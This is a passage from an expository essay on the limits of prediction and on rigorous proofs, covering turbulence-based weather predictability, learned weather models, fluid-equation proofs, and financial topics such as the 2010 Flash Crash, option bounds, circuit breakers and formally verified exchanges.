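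A step takes roughly as long as an eddy of that size needs to turn over, which is its size divided by its speed. In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the speed of an eddy of size $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$, so its turnover time is proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Each halving of the size therefore multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3} \approx 0.63$. If the step at the largest scale takes a time $T$, all the steps together take

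$$T\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1 - 2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,T.$$

With $T = 5$ days, the total is 13.5 days. The first halving adds 3.1 days and the second adds 2.0, while all the terms after the tenth together add about three hours. Palmer makes the same argument with a factor of one half per step, so a horizon of 7 days can be extended to at most 14.

Lorenz had published the idea in 1969, with a simplified model of turbulence in which motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, those the size of a cyclone for a few days, and the largest for a few weeks. He proposed that two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

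The halvings end after about 30 steps, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than a few millimetres. As long as the flow stays smooth, it has a finite largest Lyapunov exponent, and more digits of precision extend the forecast horizon. But the smallest eddies set that exponent, and they turn over in a fraction of a second. Once observations resolved these eddies, each further digit would add about a second.

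### Steep and shallow energy spectra

The factor of 0.63 depends on how the wind's energy is distributed across scales. If the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves per unit of length) is proportional to $k^{-p}$, then eddies of size $\ell$ have a turnover time proportional to $\ell^{(3-p)/2}$, so halving their size multiplies the time by $2^{-(3-p)/2}$.

| Exponent $p$ | Factor per halving | Total time, in units of $T$ |
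|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1 | no limit |

At $p = 3$, each halving adds the same amount of time, as each extra digit of precision does in the Lorenz system. A finite limit therefore exists only if the spectrum is shallower, with $p < 3$.

The atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) gives an exponent of 3 for synoptic scales, the size of cyclones. Below a few hundred kilometres, the spectrum flattens to about 5/3. If each halving of the smallest well-observed scale from 3,200 km to 400 km adds two days of predictability, the three halvings add six days. The next three add 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 days, and all the halvings below 400 km add only 3.4 days in total. Most of the benefit therefore comes from observing the larger scales well, but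 the limit is finite only because the gains shrink at the smaller scales.

Several researchers dispute this account. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who consider Lorenz's 1969 model a good illustration of chaos but a poor measure of the atmosphere's predictability limit. The model leaves out friction and the process by which cyclones draw energy from temperature contrasts, and Lorenz later acknowledged the criticism. Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich found that errors can grow at all scales at once instead of spreading step by step from small scales to larger ones. In that case, small errors in the large-scale flow may matter more than disturbances the size of a butterfly.

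### Testing the limit with almost identical forecasts

To estimate the limit, meteorologists run a weather model several times from almost identical states and measure how fast the runs diverge. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model, which had more than 900 million grid points, 9 km apart horizontally. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the observations in one set of runs, and by a tenth of that in the other.

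With realistic uncertainty in their starting conditions, the runs became as different as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of that uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. After 15 days, one of the runs with nearly perfect starting conditions showed slightly mild weather in northern Europe, where a cold spell had actually occurred. Differences grew similarly in a single pair of 10-day runs of an American model with a 3 km grid.

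The limit of predictability depends strongly on spatial scale. Even with the smaller errors, winds at scales below 200 km became unpredictable in less than 3 days, and those at scales below 1,000 km in less than 10 days.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with the equation

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1 - \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of its final level. The rate $\alpha$ describes ordinary exponential growth. The term $\beta$ stands for errors that keep arriving from small scales, so the error grows even when $\varepsilon$ is almost zero. Taking $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.005$ per day as round numbers for illustration, the times in days until $\varepsilon$ reaches one half are:

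| Initial $\varepsilon$ | Without $\beta$ | With $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 18.4 | 9.1 |
| 0 | no limit | 9.2 |

By this equation, reducing the errors below a tenth of today's would extend the forecast range by perhaps hours or even minutes. This is an extrapolation, because the equation has the limit built in through $\beta$ and the experiments tested only one reduction. All the runs in a set also use the same model, so they don't measure the effect of model errors. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, according to *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

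### Learned weather models and the butterfly effect

Some newer weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and they can forecast as well as physics-based models or better. Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, also reproduces the butterfly effect. They divided the usual initial uncertainty by 1,000 and compared how differences between forecasts grew in Pangu-Weather and in ICON, a physics-based model. The differences grew very rapidly at first in ICON, starting in areas with thunderstorms, but only slowly in Pangu-Weather, as if there were no finite limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

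*Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six learned models. Some showed no rapid error growth. Others did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases the result changed when the same model ran on a different type of processor.

For all six models, the differences between starting states were artificially small and imposed from outside. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) instead examines four models that generate their own range of forecasts, using 50 forecasts per model from one date. At large scales, the spread between forecasts grew realistically. At scales around 400 km, three of the models started with the maximum possible spread, so they couldn't show rapid growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of that spread, which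 did not grow towards the maximum as expected. The evidence for a missing butterfly effect at that scale therefore comes from one model and one date.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on another of Lorenz's systems, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the correct value. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

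Pangu-Weather, which consists of separate networks for different time steps, showed a similar trade-off. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much as they do in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of the skill may be lost simply because the hourly network adds its own error 24 times a day.

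If small disturbances grow more slowly in a learned weather model than in the real atmosphere, the model's reachable set will be too small. A solver could then certify a prediction horizon that is correct for the model but too long for the atmosphere. Such a model can still forecast very well from today's imperfect data, but it is unsuitable for proving how the atmosphere responds to every possible small disturbance.

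### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested whether any starting state would make GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, follow the real weather for longer than two weeks. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly compared the forecast with the actual weather and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error.

The adjusted starts cut the mean squared error at 10 days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases, optimised over 32 days with higher numerical precision, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, compared with about 10 days for ordinary forecasts. A forecast usually counts as useful while the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal weather is at least 0.6.

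This is a form of shadowing, with a starting point chosen to fit later events. Vonich and Hakim point out that nobody could have found these starting points in advance, but they still regard the result as evidence that the large-scale flow is predictable for over 30 days. They argue that GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent thunderstorms, so if it can follow the real weather for a month, small-scale errors may have little effect on large scales.

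But one good initial state doesn't show that nearby states are good too. Any deterministic system, however chaotic, can be forecast perfectly forever from its exact initial state. In GraphCast, small differences double about once a day after an initial decline. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of more than 100 million over 27.5 days, so using such an initial state would require knowing it extremely precisely.

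The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states unchanged and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers cut the error at day ten by 71%.

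A correct forecast for a past month can therefore come from a better starting state, from a model made to fit that month, or from both. Vonich and Hakim now say this makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, the benefit in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%, which suggests that part of the correction is real. The two models may still share some errors, since both learned from the same record of past weather.

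### Forecast skill, ensemble probabilities and sound bounds

Forecast skill is an average over past cases. A correlation of 0.6 at ten days means that ten-day forecasts have been useful on average, but it does not bound the error of the next one. The range of useful forecasts grew steadily from about 7 days to about 10 over the thirty years before Zhang and colleagues' study.

An ensemble forecast estimates probabilities by running a model about 50 times from slightly different states. If 15 runs produce a storm, the forecasting centre may report a 30% chance. Meteorologists can check these forecasts by counting how often storms followed when the forecast was 30%. Ensembles also show when the weather is unusually predictable, because the runs then stay close together. Palmer describes how aid agencies send food and medicine before a disaster, once the ensemble probability passes a level set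 in advance.

An ensemble, like any set of simulations, proves nothing about runs outside it. Even if the 50 runs were a fair sample of the possible weather, a storm with a 5.8% probability would be missing from all of them one time in twenty.

A sound bound must cover every starting state consistent with the observations, and present methods are far from computing one for a weather model. Lohner's method stores a matrix with a row and a column for each variable. Even with only one variable for each of the ECMWF model's 900 million grid points, the matrix would fill about 6.5 billion gigabytes. Plain boxes need little memory, but they are subject to the wrapping effect.

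Simple worst-case estimates would also become useless very early. Where the wind slows by 10 m/s between two grid points 9 km apart, errors can grow at a rate of about 0.001 per second. A logarithmic norm that allowed this rate everywhere would let errors grow tenfold every 35 minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, wind errors took three to four days to grow tenfold. Much of this gap comes from the estimate, and a better method could reduce it, but the actual growth of errors would still make any bound on a storm's position useless within about two weeks.

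### Proofs about fluid equations

The equations of fluid motion are partial differential equations. Their state is a field, such as the wind at every point, so it has infinitely many variables. Solvers for a finite number of variables can still handle some of these equations, because viscosity quickly suppresses fine detail.

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts and thin films of liquid, is a standard example:

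$$u_t = -\nu u_{xxxx} - u_{xx} + 2u u_x.$$

Splitting $u$ into sine waves gives one coefficient $a_k$ for each wavenumber $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, with

$$a_k' = k^2(1 - \nu k^2)\,a_k + N_k,$$

where $N_k$ contains products of the coefficients. For $\nu = 0.1212$, the first two waves grow by themselves, at rates of 0.88 and 2.06. The third decays at a rate of 0.82, and the tenth at about 1,100.

A validated solver follows the first several coefficients one by one. For all the others, it assumes a bound such as $|a_k| \le C/k^s$, from which it can derive a bound of the form $|N_k| \le D/k^{s-1}$. No coefficient can then cross its limit as long as

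$$k(\nu k^2 - 1)\,C > D.$$

The left side increases with $k$, so checking the first of these coefficients covers the infinitely many that follow. The equation is extremely stiff because its decay rates rise without limit, but the solver doesn't need tiny steps for the fast-decaying part because it only checks that this part stays within the bound.

With this approach, Daniel Wilczak and Piotr Zgliczyński proved in 2020 that the equation is chaotic at $\nu = 0.1212$. They enclosed the flow from one crossing of a surface to the next, as Tucker did for the Lorenz system, and showed that it stretches certain sets of states across one another. The equation therefore has infinitely many periodic orbits, as well as trajectories that switch between the sets in irregular patterns. The proof doesn't show that typical trajectories behave this way.

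The atmosphere has far more than two growing waves. Viscosity dominates only at scales of a few millimetres, and dividing the lowest 10 km of air into 3 mm cells would take about $2 \times 10^{26}$ cells.

**Two-dimensional flow.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe ordinary viscous fluids. In two dimensions, mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for all time and stay within fixed bounds. Take a square region of width $L$ whose opposite edges join up, with no average wind, and let $U$ be the root-mean-square wind speed. If outside forces accelerate the air by at most $F$ on the same kind of average, then

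$$U' \le -\nu\left(\frac{2\pi}{L}\right)^2 U + F,$$

where $\nu$ is now the viscosity of the fluid. So $U$ eventually falls to $F L^2/(4\pi^2\nu)$ or stays only slightly above it. A similar inequality limits the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins locally, and this prevents the flow from becoming infinitely sharp.

Such a bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. For air in a square 1,000 km wide, with forces that would add 1 m/s to the wind speed each day, it allows winds of $2 \times 10^{10}$ m/s, about 65 times the speed of light, because the viscosity of air is too weak to slow motions 1,000 km across. In a simplified model where surface friction removes 20% of the wind speed per day, the same calculation gives a limit of 5 m/s.

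**Three-dimensional flow.** The bound on energy also holds in three dimensions, but the one on vorticity doesn't carry over, because a flow can stretch a vortex and make it spin faster. Whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, in which a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its energy stays finite. Another AI model then translated the proof into Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. When the article appeared, nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

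The proof uses a smooth outside force on the fluid, as Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* explains. The official problem allows such a force in a counterexample, but many mathematicians care most about a fluid with no outside force, and a proof with a force doesn't settle that case. This is presumably why Howlett (2026) wrote on 21 September, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. A check in Lean can't resolve that dispute, because it shows that a statement follows from the axioms, not that the statement is the one people wanted proved.

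Whether Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up matters less for weather proofs than it may seem. A weather model with cells kilometres wide can't represent a vortex that shrinks to a point. Even for the exact equations, a solver doesn't need a general theorem, because Sergei Chernyshenko and colleagues showed in 2007 that a sufficiently accurate numerical solution of a particular flow can prove that the true solution stays smooth over the same period. Palmer considers it unknown whether Lorenz's finite limit on predictability is a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, and a blow-up in one specially forced flow would not establish that limit for ordinary weather.

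### What a weather proof could and couldn't cover

Useful proofs are possible where the answer doesn't depend on the position of a particular storm.

| Statement | Could a useful proof support it? |
|---|---|
| The total wind energy in a simplified model never exceeds a given limit. | Yes, if the model's friction is strong enough, as in the 5 m/s example. |
| Smoke from a fire travels at most 54 km in the next 30 minutes. | Yes, given a wind limit of 30 m/s for that time. |
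| The long-run average heat flow through a model layer of air stays below a given value. | Yes, though the value may be far too high. |
| No thunderstorm will hit a given airport in ten days. | No. Storms of that size become unpredictable within about three days. |
| The temperature in Oslo three weeks from now will be within 2 °C of a forecast. | No. The reachable set would be about as wide as the normal range for the season. |
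| The chance of a flood next week is below 1%. | Not from an enclosure alone, which contains no probabilities. |
| The real climate will never produce a wind above a given speed. | No. A proof covers only the model, and a model may leave out the cause of the worst storms. |

In 1996 Charles Doering and Peter Constantin bounded the average heat flow through a layer of fluid heated from below, with a proof that works even in three dimensions. Their method is related to the one used to bound averages for the Lorenz system. They showed that heat flow rises at most as the square root of the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly the heating drives the fluid. In experiments it rises more slowly, roughly as the 0.3 power, so under strong heating their limit is about a hundred times too high. But the limit holds for all time and doesn't require the flow to stay smooth.

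The smoke example needs a limit on the wind, which a proof could assume and an instrument could monitor. Engineers can likewise prove that a crane or a drone is safe in any wind up to a stated speed, and have it shut down or land when the measured wind approaches that speed. The proof then depends on how much the wind can increase in the seconds or minutes it takes to shut down or land, rather than over days.

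## Financial markets

Share prices, unlike the atmosphere, have no agreed equation of motion, so a solver cannot compute an enclosure for them. The atmosphere's equations are well known, even though nobody can solve them far ahead.

*Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part II* (2014) proposes a deterministic price model built from rules that traders follow. With one choice of parameters, small differences grow at a rate of about 0.74 per step, but this rate depends on the parameters. The parameters describe how people trade, which people can change at any time.

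Traders also react to forecasts. If they all believed a proof that a share priced at 100 today would cost 110 tomorrow, they would buy it today until it cost nearly 110, and the predicted rise would not happen.

Finally, prices can jump, and a jump has no finite speed of change, which a validated solver needs to find its rough enclosure. In November 2026 Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% in early trading after its chief executive resigned, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. Eleven days later the company reinstated him, and the shares rose 29% in premarket trading, according to Ziady and Towfighi's *Nvidia shares soar 29% premarket after Huang reinstated as CEO*. Some large moves have no clear cause, such as the 10% fall in South Korea's Kospi index on 23 June 2026, for which Goldman and Towfighi (2026) found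 no obvious catalyst in *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off*.

### Tests for chaos in price data

Without an equation, researchers have tried to estimate a Lyapunov exponent from the prices. The usual method takes short stretches of the record, such as five successive daily returns, and treats each as a point in five-dimensional space. For each point, it finds the nearest other point and measures how far apart the two histories are one day later, two days later and so on. If the average logarithm of this distance rises linearly with time, the slope is the estimated exponent.

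*Evidence of chaos and nonlinear dynamics in the Peruvian financial market* (2015) applied two versions of this method to the shares of the mining company Minsur. It found nonlinear dependence in the data but, despite its title, could not conclude that they were chaotic. According to *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether financial data are chaotic. Some see little robust evidence of chaos with few variables, but a study of 14 currency pairs found signs of chaos in records of individual price changes and argued that coarser sampling destroys those signs.

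Pure noise can produce a positive exponent. In a series of 1,000 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the closest value to any given number is typically about 0.0005 away, but the numbers that follow these two are on average a third apart. The exponent measured over this first step alone is about 6.7. With 10,000 numbers it is about 9.0, although a true exponent would not depend on the length of the series. The Peruvian study warns that some researchers have used only the first step. *Estimating the predictability of economic and financial time series* (2012) cites a 1998 analysis by Tanaka, Aihara and Taki of positive exponents from random series.

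Short records also make exponential growth hard to recognise. Ten years of daily prices give about 2,500 points. When these are spread over five dimensions, nearest neighbours are roughly a fifth of the full range apart, so the distance between them can grow only about fivefold before it reaches the size of the whole data set.

In 2004, Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton published a test for chaos that helps with noisy data. It fits a neural network to the data and estimates the Lyapunov exponent with a margin of error. The test rejected chaos in most cases when applied to daily stock returns.

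Even a reliable estimate of a Lyapunov exponent could not support a sound bound, because the exponent is an average. A price record, however long, is also consistent with any price tomorrow. Ruling out a fall of 50% requires an assumption about the market, which data can make plausible but can't prove.

### The Flash Crash

A bound on prices would have to contain movements like those in the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two main US market regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints its summary.

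By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large US companies was already down about 2.5%. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

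At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) measured a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. They conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

Many shares kept falling because the firms that normally buy and sell them had switched off their systems. The only orders left for some shares were stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that met a duty to quote a price. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from the earlier price, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $0.01 at 2:47:54 p.m. Eastern time, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. By then, the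 index futures had been recovering for more than two minutes.

The fastest fall in the index futures was 1.7% in 15 seconds, and Accenture's share price fell faster than that. Even if 1.7% per 15 seconds were a valid limit on how quickly a price can drop, it would allow a price to fall by a factor of about 400 billion in a US trading day, which has 1,560 such intervals.

### Bounds on the price of an option

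Some statements about markets hold on every price path, including paths with jumps. The simplest ones are about a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price $K$ on a fixed date. If the share costs $S_T$ on that date, the option pays $\max(S_T - K, 0)$.

Let $S$ be the share's price today and $C$ the option's price. Let $B$ be the price today of a safe bond that pays 1 on the final date, and suppose that the share pays no dividends. Then

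$$\max(S - KB,\ 0) \le C \le S.$$

$C$ can't exceed $S$, because otherwise a trader could sell the option, buy the share and keep the difference as a free profit. On the final date the trader would owe either $S_T - K$ or nothing, and the share, worth $S_T$, would cover the debt.

Now suppose that $C$ is below $S - KB$. A trader borrows a share and sells it, then buys the option and $K$ bonds, and again has money left over. On the final date the bonds pay $K$. If the share costs more than $K$, the trader uses the option to buy it for $K$ and returns it. If it costs less, the trader buys it in the market, returns it and keeps the rest of the $K$. An option never obliges its owner to pay anything, so its price can't be negative.

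With $S = K = 100$ and $B = 0.97$, the option must cost between 3 and 100. This range is very wide, but the prices of other options can narrow it. Half a call with $K = 90$ and half a call with $K = 110$ together always pay at least as much as one call with $K = 100$. If the call with $K = 90$ costs 16 and the call with $K = 110$ costs 6, the call with $K = 100$ can cost at most 11. The Black–Scholes formula gives a single price, but it assumes that the share price moves without jumps and that its volatility is known.

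The comparison of payoffs is a theorem that holds for all possible prices. The bound on $C$ also depends on traders being able and willing to take the free profit. They need to borrow shares and trade at the quoted prices, which was difficult for several minutes on 6 May 2010.

### A hedge that works on every path

The same reasoning applies to contracts that depend on the whole price path. Suppose interest rates are zero and a bank promises to pay $30 at the end of the year if a share, now at $100, reaches $150 before then.

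The bank can protect itself by buying 0.2 shares for $20. If the price reaches $150, the bank sells them for at least $30. If the price never reaches $150, the bank owes nothing.

A call option makes this cheaper. Suppose a call with $K = 120$ that expires at the end of the year costs $3. The bank buys one, and if the share price reaches $150, the bank borrows a share and sells it immediately. At the end of the year, it buys a share to return. The table shows four possible paths.

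| Share price over the year | Call pays | Gain on borrowed share | Total | Bank owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 140, 80 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 130, 140 | 20 | none | 20 | 0 |
| 100, 150, 200 | 80 | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 100, 160, 90 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

The total is always enough. If $S_\tau$ is the price at which the bank sells the borrowed share, the hedge pays

$$\max(S_T - 120,\ 0) + S_\tau - S_T \ \ge\ S_\tau - 120 \ \ge\ 30.$$

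The bank therefore needs only $3 and doesn't have to estimate how likely the share is to reach $150. An upward jump past $150, as in the last path, only helps. But the bank must be able to sell at $150 or more. If the price has dropped back to $145 by the time the order goes through, the hedge may be $5 short. The option's seller must also be able to pay.

Mathematicians call this semi-static hedging, because the bank buys the option once and afterwards trades only the share. *The maximum maximum of a martingale with given n marginals* (2012) extends the hedge to options with several expiry dates. *A trajectorial interpretation of Doob's martingale inequalities* (2012) proves a similar inequality, in which the square of the highest price is never more than four times the square of the final price plus the gain or loss from a fixed trading rule. The proof only rearranges terms and completes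 squares.

If the share price is a martingale, a random process whose expected change is always zero, trading it makes no profit on average. Averaging one of these inequalities over all paths then turns the cost of a hedge into a bound on a probability. *On pathwise counterparts of Doob's maximal inequalities* (Gushchin, 2014) derives classical bounds on the chance of exceeding a level this way. In the example, the hedge with shares alone limits the chance of reaching $150 to 20/30, or 67%. The hedge with the call limits it to 3/30, or 10%, in every martingale model that agrees with the option's price. Real share prices need not follow such a model, so the true chance may be higher, but the hedge still works.

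Conversely, *A model-free version of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing* (2013) proves that, under suitable conditions, a bound of this type on all martingales guarantees that a matching hedge exists. Finding the hedge may still be hard.

### Leverage and short selling

An investor who pays for shares in full can't lose more than the purchase price, because a share's price can't fall below zero and shareholders aren't liable for the company's debts. This bound holds over any time horizon, including through crashes.

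An investor who borrows to buy shares can lose more than the stake. Suppose someone with $100 borrows another $400 and buys $500 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the whole stake is lost. If they fall by 60%, they are worth $200 and the investor still owes $400. In general, if the shares are worth $L$ times the stake when bought, a fall of more than $1/L$ leaves the investor owing more than the shares are worth.

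Brokers try to prevent this by selling the shares before the stake is gone, and investors can place stop-loss orders, which sell once the price falls to a set level. Neither guarantees the sale price. If a share closes at $100 and opens at $60, a stop-loss order at $90 sells at about $60. On 6 May 2010, many of the trades at absurd prices came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders.

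A put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, restores the bound. If the investor with $500 of shares also holds puts that guarantee a sale for $425, at least $25 remains after repaying the loan, whatever happens to the price. That figure excludes the cost of the puts, and the guarantee holds only if the firm that sold them can meet its obligation.

Short sellers sell borrowed shares and have to buy them back later. Their potential loss has no upper limit because the share price has none. When Nvidia's shares rose by 29% before the market opened, someone with a short position worth four times their own capital lost 116% of that capital.

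Even the lower price limit of zero applies only to some assets. On 20 April 2020 a US crude oil contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel, because holders who couldn't store the oil paid others to take it.

### Circuit breakers and price limits

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large fall, so it may seem to bound prices. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the US rules, which measure the fall in the S&P 500 index from its previous close.

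| Fall from previous close | Effect on trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | at least a 15-minute halt, if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | the same |
| 20% | a halt for the rest of the day, at any time |

The first two halts can each happen only once a day. The next day starts again from the new close, so even if no day's fall could ever exceed a threshold, the losses could add up quickly. An index that starts at 100 could end up at the following levels:

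| Fall each day | After 5 days | After 10 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 | 48 | 23 |
| 13% | 50 | 25 | 6 |
| 20% | 33 | 11 | 1 |

Falls of just under 7% may not trigger a halt. In April 2025 US shares lost 10% in two days, but the index was never down more than 5.97% on the second day, as BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in U.S* (2025) reported.

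The index can fall by more than the 7% threshold in a day. The rule starts a halt once the index has fallen that far, but it doesn't prevent trades at lower levels, either before the halt takes effect or after it ends. If every share opened 25% lower after bad news overnight, the index would pass all three thresholds without stopping at any of them.

The four halts of March 2020 show how little the first threshold limits the daily loss. These are the times and closing levels from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

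| Date | Index passed −7% | Close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had begun trading. When they did, prices were even lower.

In South Korea, the KOSPI index must stay at least 8% down for a full minute before trading stops, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). The index can fall much further in that minute. During the halt, US funds that hold Korean shares may go on trading.

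Futures exchanges also use hard limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price. A hard limit bounds the recorded price but doesn't guarantee that anyone will trade at the limit. Before the first three halts of March 2020, S&P 500 futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5%. Anyone who wanted to sell had to find a buyer at a price that most traders thought too high, or wait and sell for less. The exchange later widened the limit to 7%.

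Upward limits have the same weakness. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) reported that Nasdaq-100 futures stopped at their limit of 7% up on 23 November 2026. Shares opened about ten minutes later and kept rising, and the broader Nasdaq Composite gained 7.68% that day. The market-wide breakers for US shares apply only to falls, so they don't protect short sellers.

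Halts may still calm a market by giving people time to think and place new orders. The working group concluded that the March 2020 halts had done this without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices grew just after trading resumed, but that people also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. It concludes that the halts helped overall. This evidence describes how traders usually behave, so it can't replace a bound.

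### Verified exchanges

The rules of an exchange, unlike its prices, can be the subject of a complete proof. Most exchanges match orders in a continuous double auction, where each new order trades at once with the best waiting offer on the other side, if their prices are compatible. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) formalises three requirements in Coq, a proof assistant like Isabelle:

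1. Better-priced orders trade first, and among equal prices the earlier order does.
2. No buy order and sell order that could trade with each other are left waiting.
3. The exchange neither loses nor invents any part of an order.

It then proves that these requirements fully determine the result, so any two correct programs must produce the same trades from the same orders. A regulator can therefore run a verified program on an exchange's orders and compare its trades with the exchange's. If two people offer a share at $100 and the exchange sells the later one's first, the trades will differ, and the exchange must have broken one of the three rules. The method has already been used to check real data from an exchange.

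Speed matters for such a check because large exchanges handle millions of orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, reduced the time for ten million random orders from a few days to a couple of minutes, and proved that no algorithm can need asymptotically fewer steps. They also found and filled serious gaps in the specification of a data structure in Coq's standard library.

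Other auctions collect orders and then match them all at once, often at the start of the day. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) proves that its matching programs for such auctions are fair, and that no buyer pays more than they bid and no seller receives less than they asked. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) extends the proofs to orders for more than one share and tests its program on real market data.

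A verified exchange could still have produced the penny trades of the Flash Crash. When someone places an order to sell at any price and the best remaining buy order is a stub quote at $0.01, the rules require a trade at $0.01. The exchanges later cancelled those trades under a separate rule for obvious errors.

Some exchanges are short programs on a blockchain, which makes them good candidates for verification. In a common design, a pool holds $x$ coins and $y$ dollars, and every trade must keep the product $xy$ from falling. Yi Zhang, Xiaohong Chen and Daejun Park wrote a formal specification of this rule for the exchange Uniswap in 2018 and analysed the effects of rounding. Under this rule, no sequence of trades can empty the pool, because the product would then be zero.

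The rule doesn't keep the price stable. Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and $10,000, and a coin costs about $100. If someone sells it 100 coins in a single trade, the pool then holds 200 coins and must keep at least $5,000. The seller can receive up to $5,000, and the price of a coin falls by 75%, to about $25, without breaking the rule.

### Limits on positions

The car's safety proof required limits on the disturbances, rather than predictions of them. A proof about an investment can also use limits, but the only lower limit on a share's price is zero.

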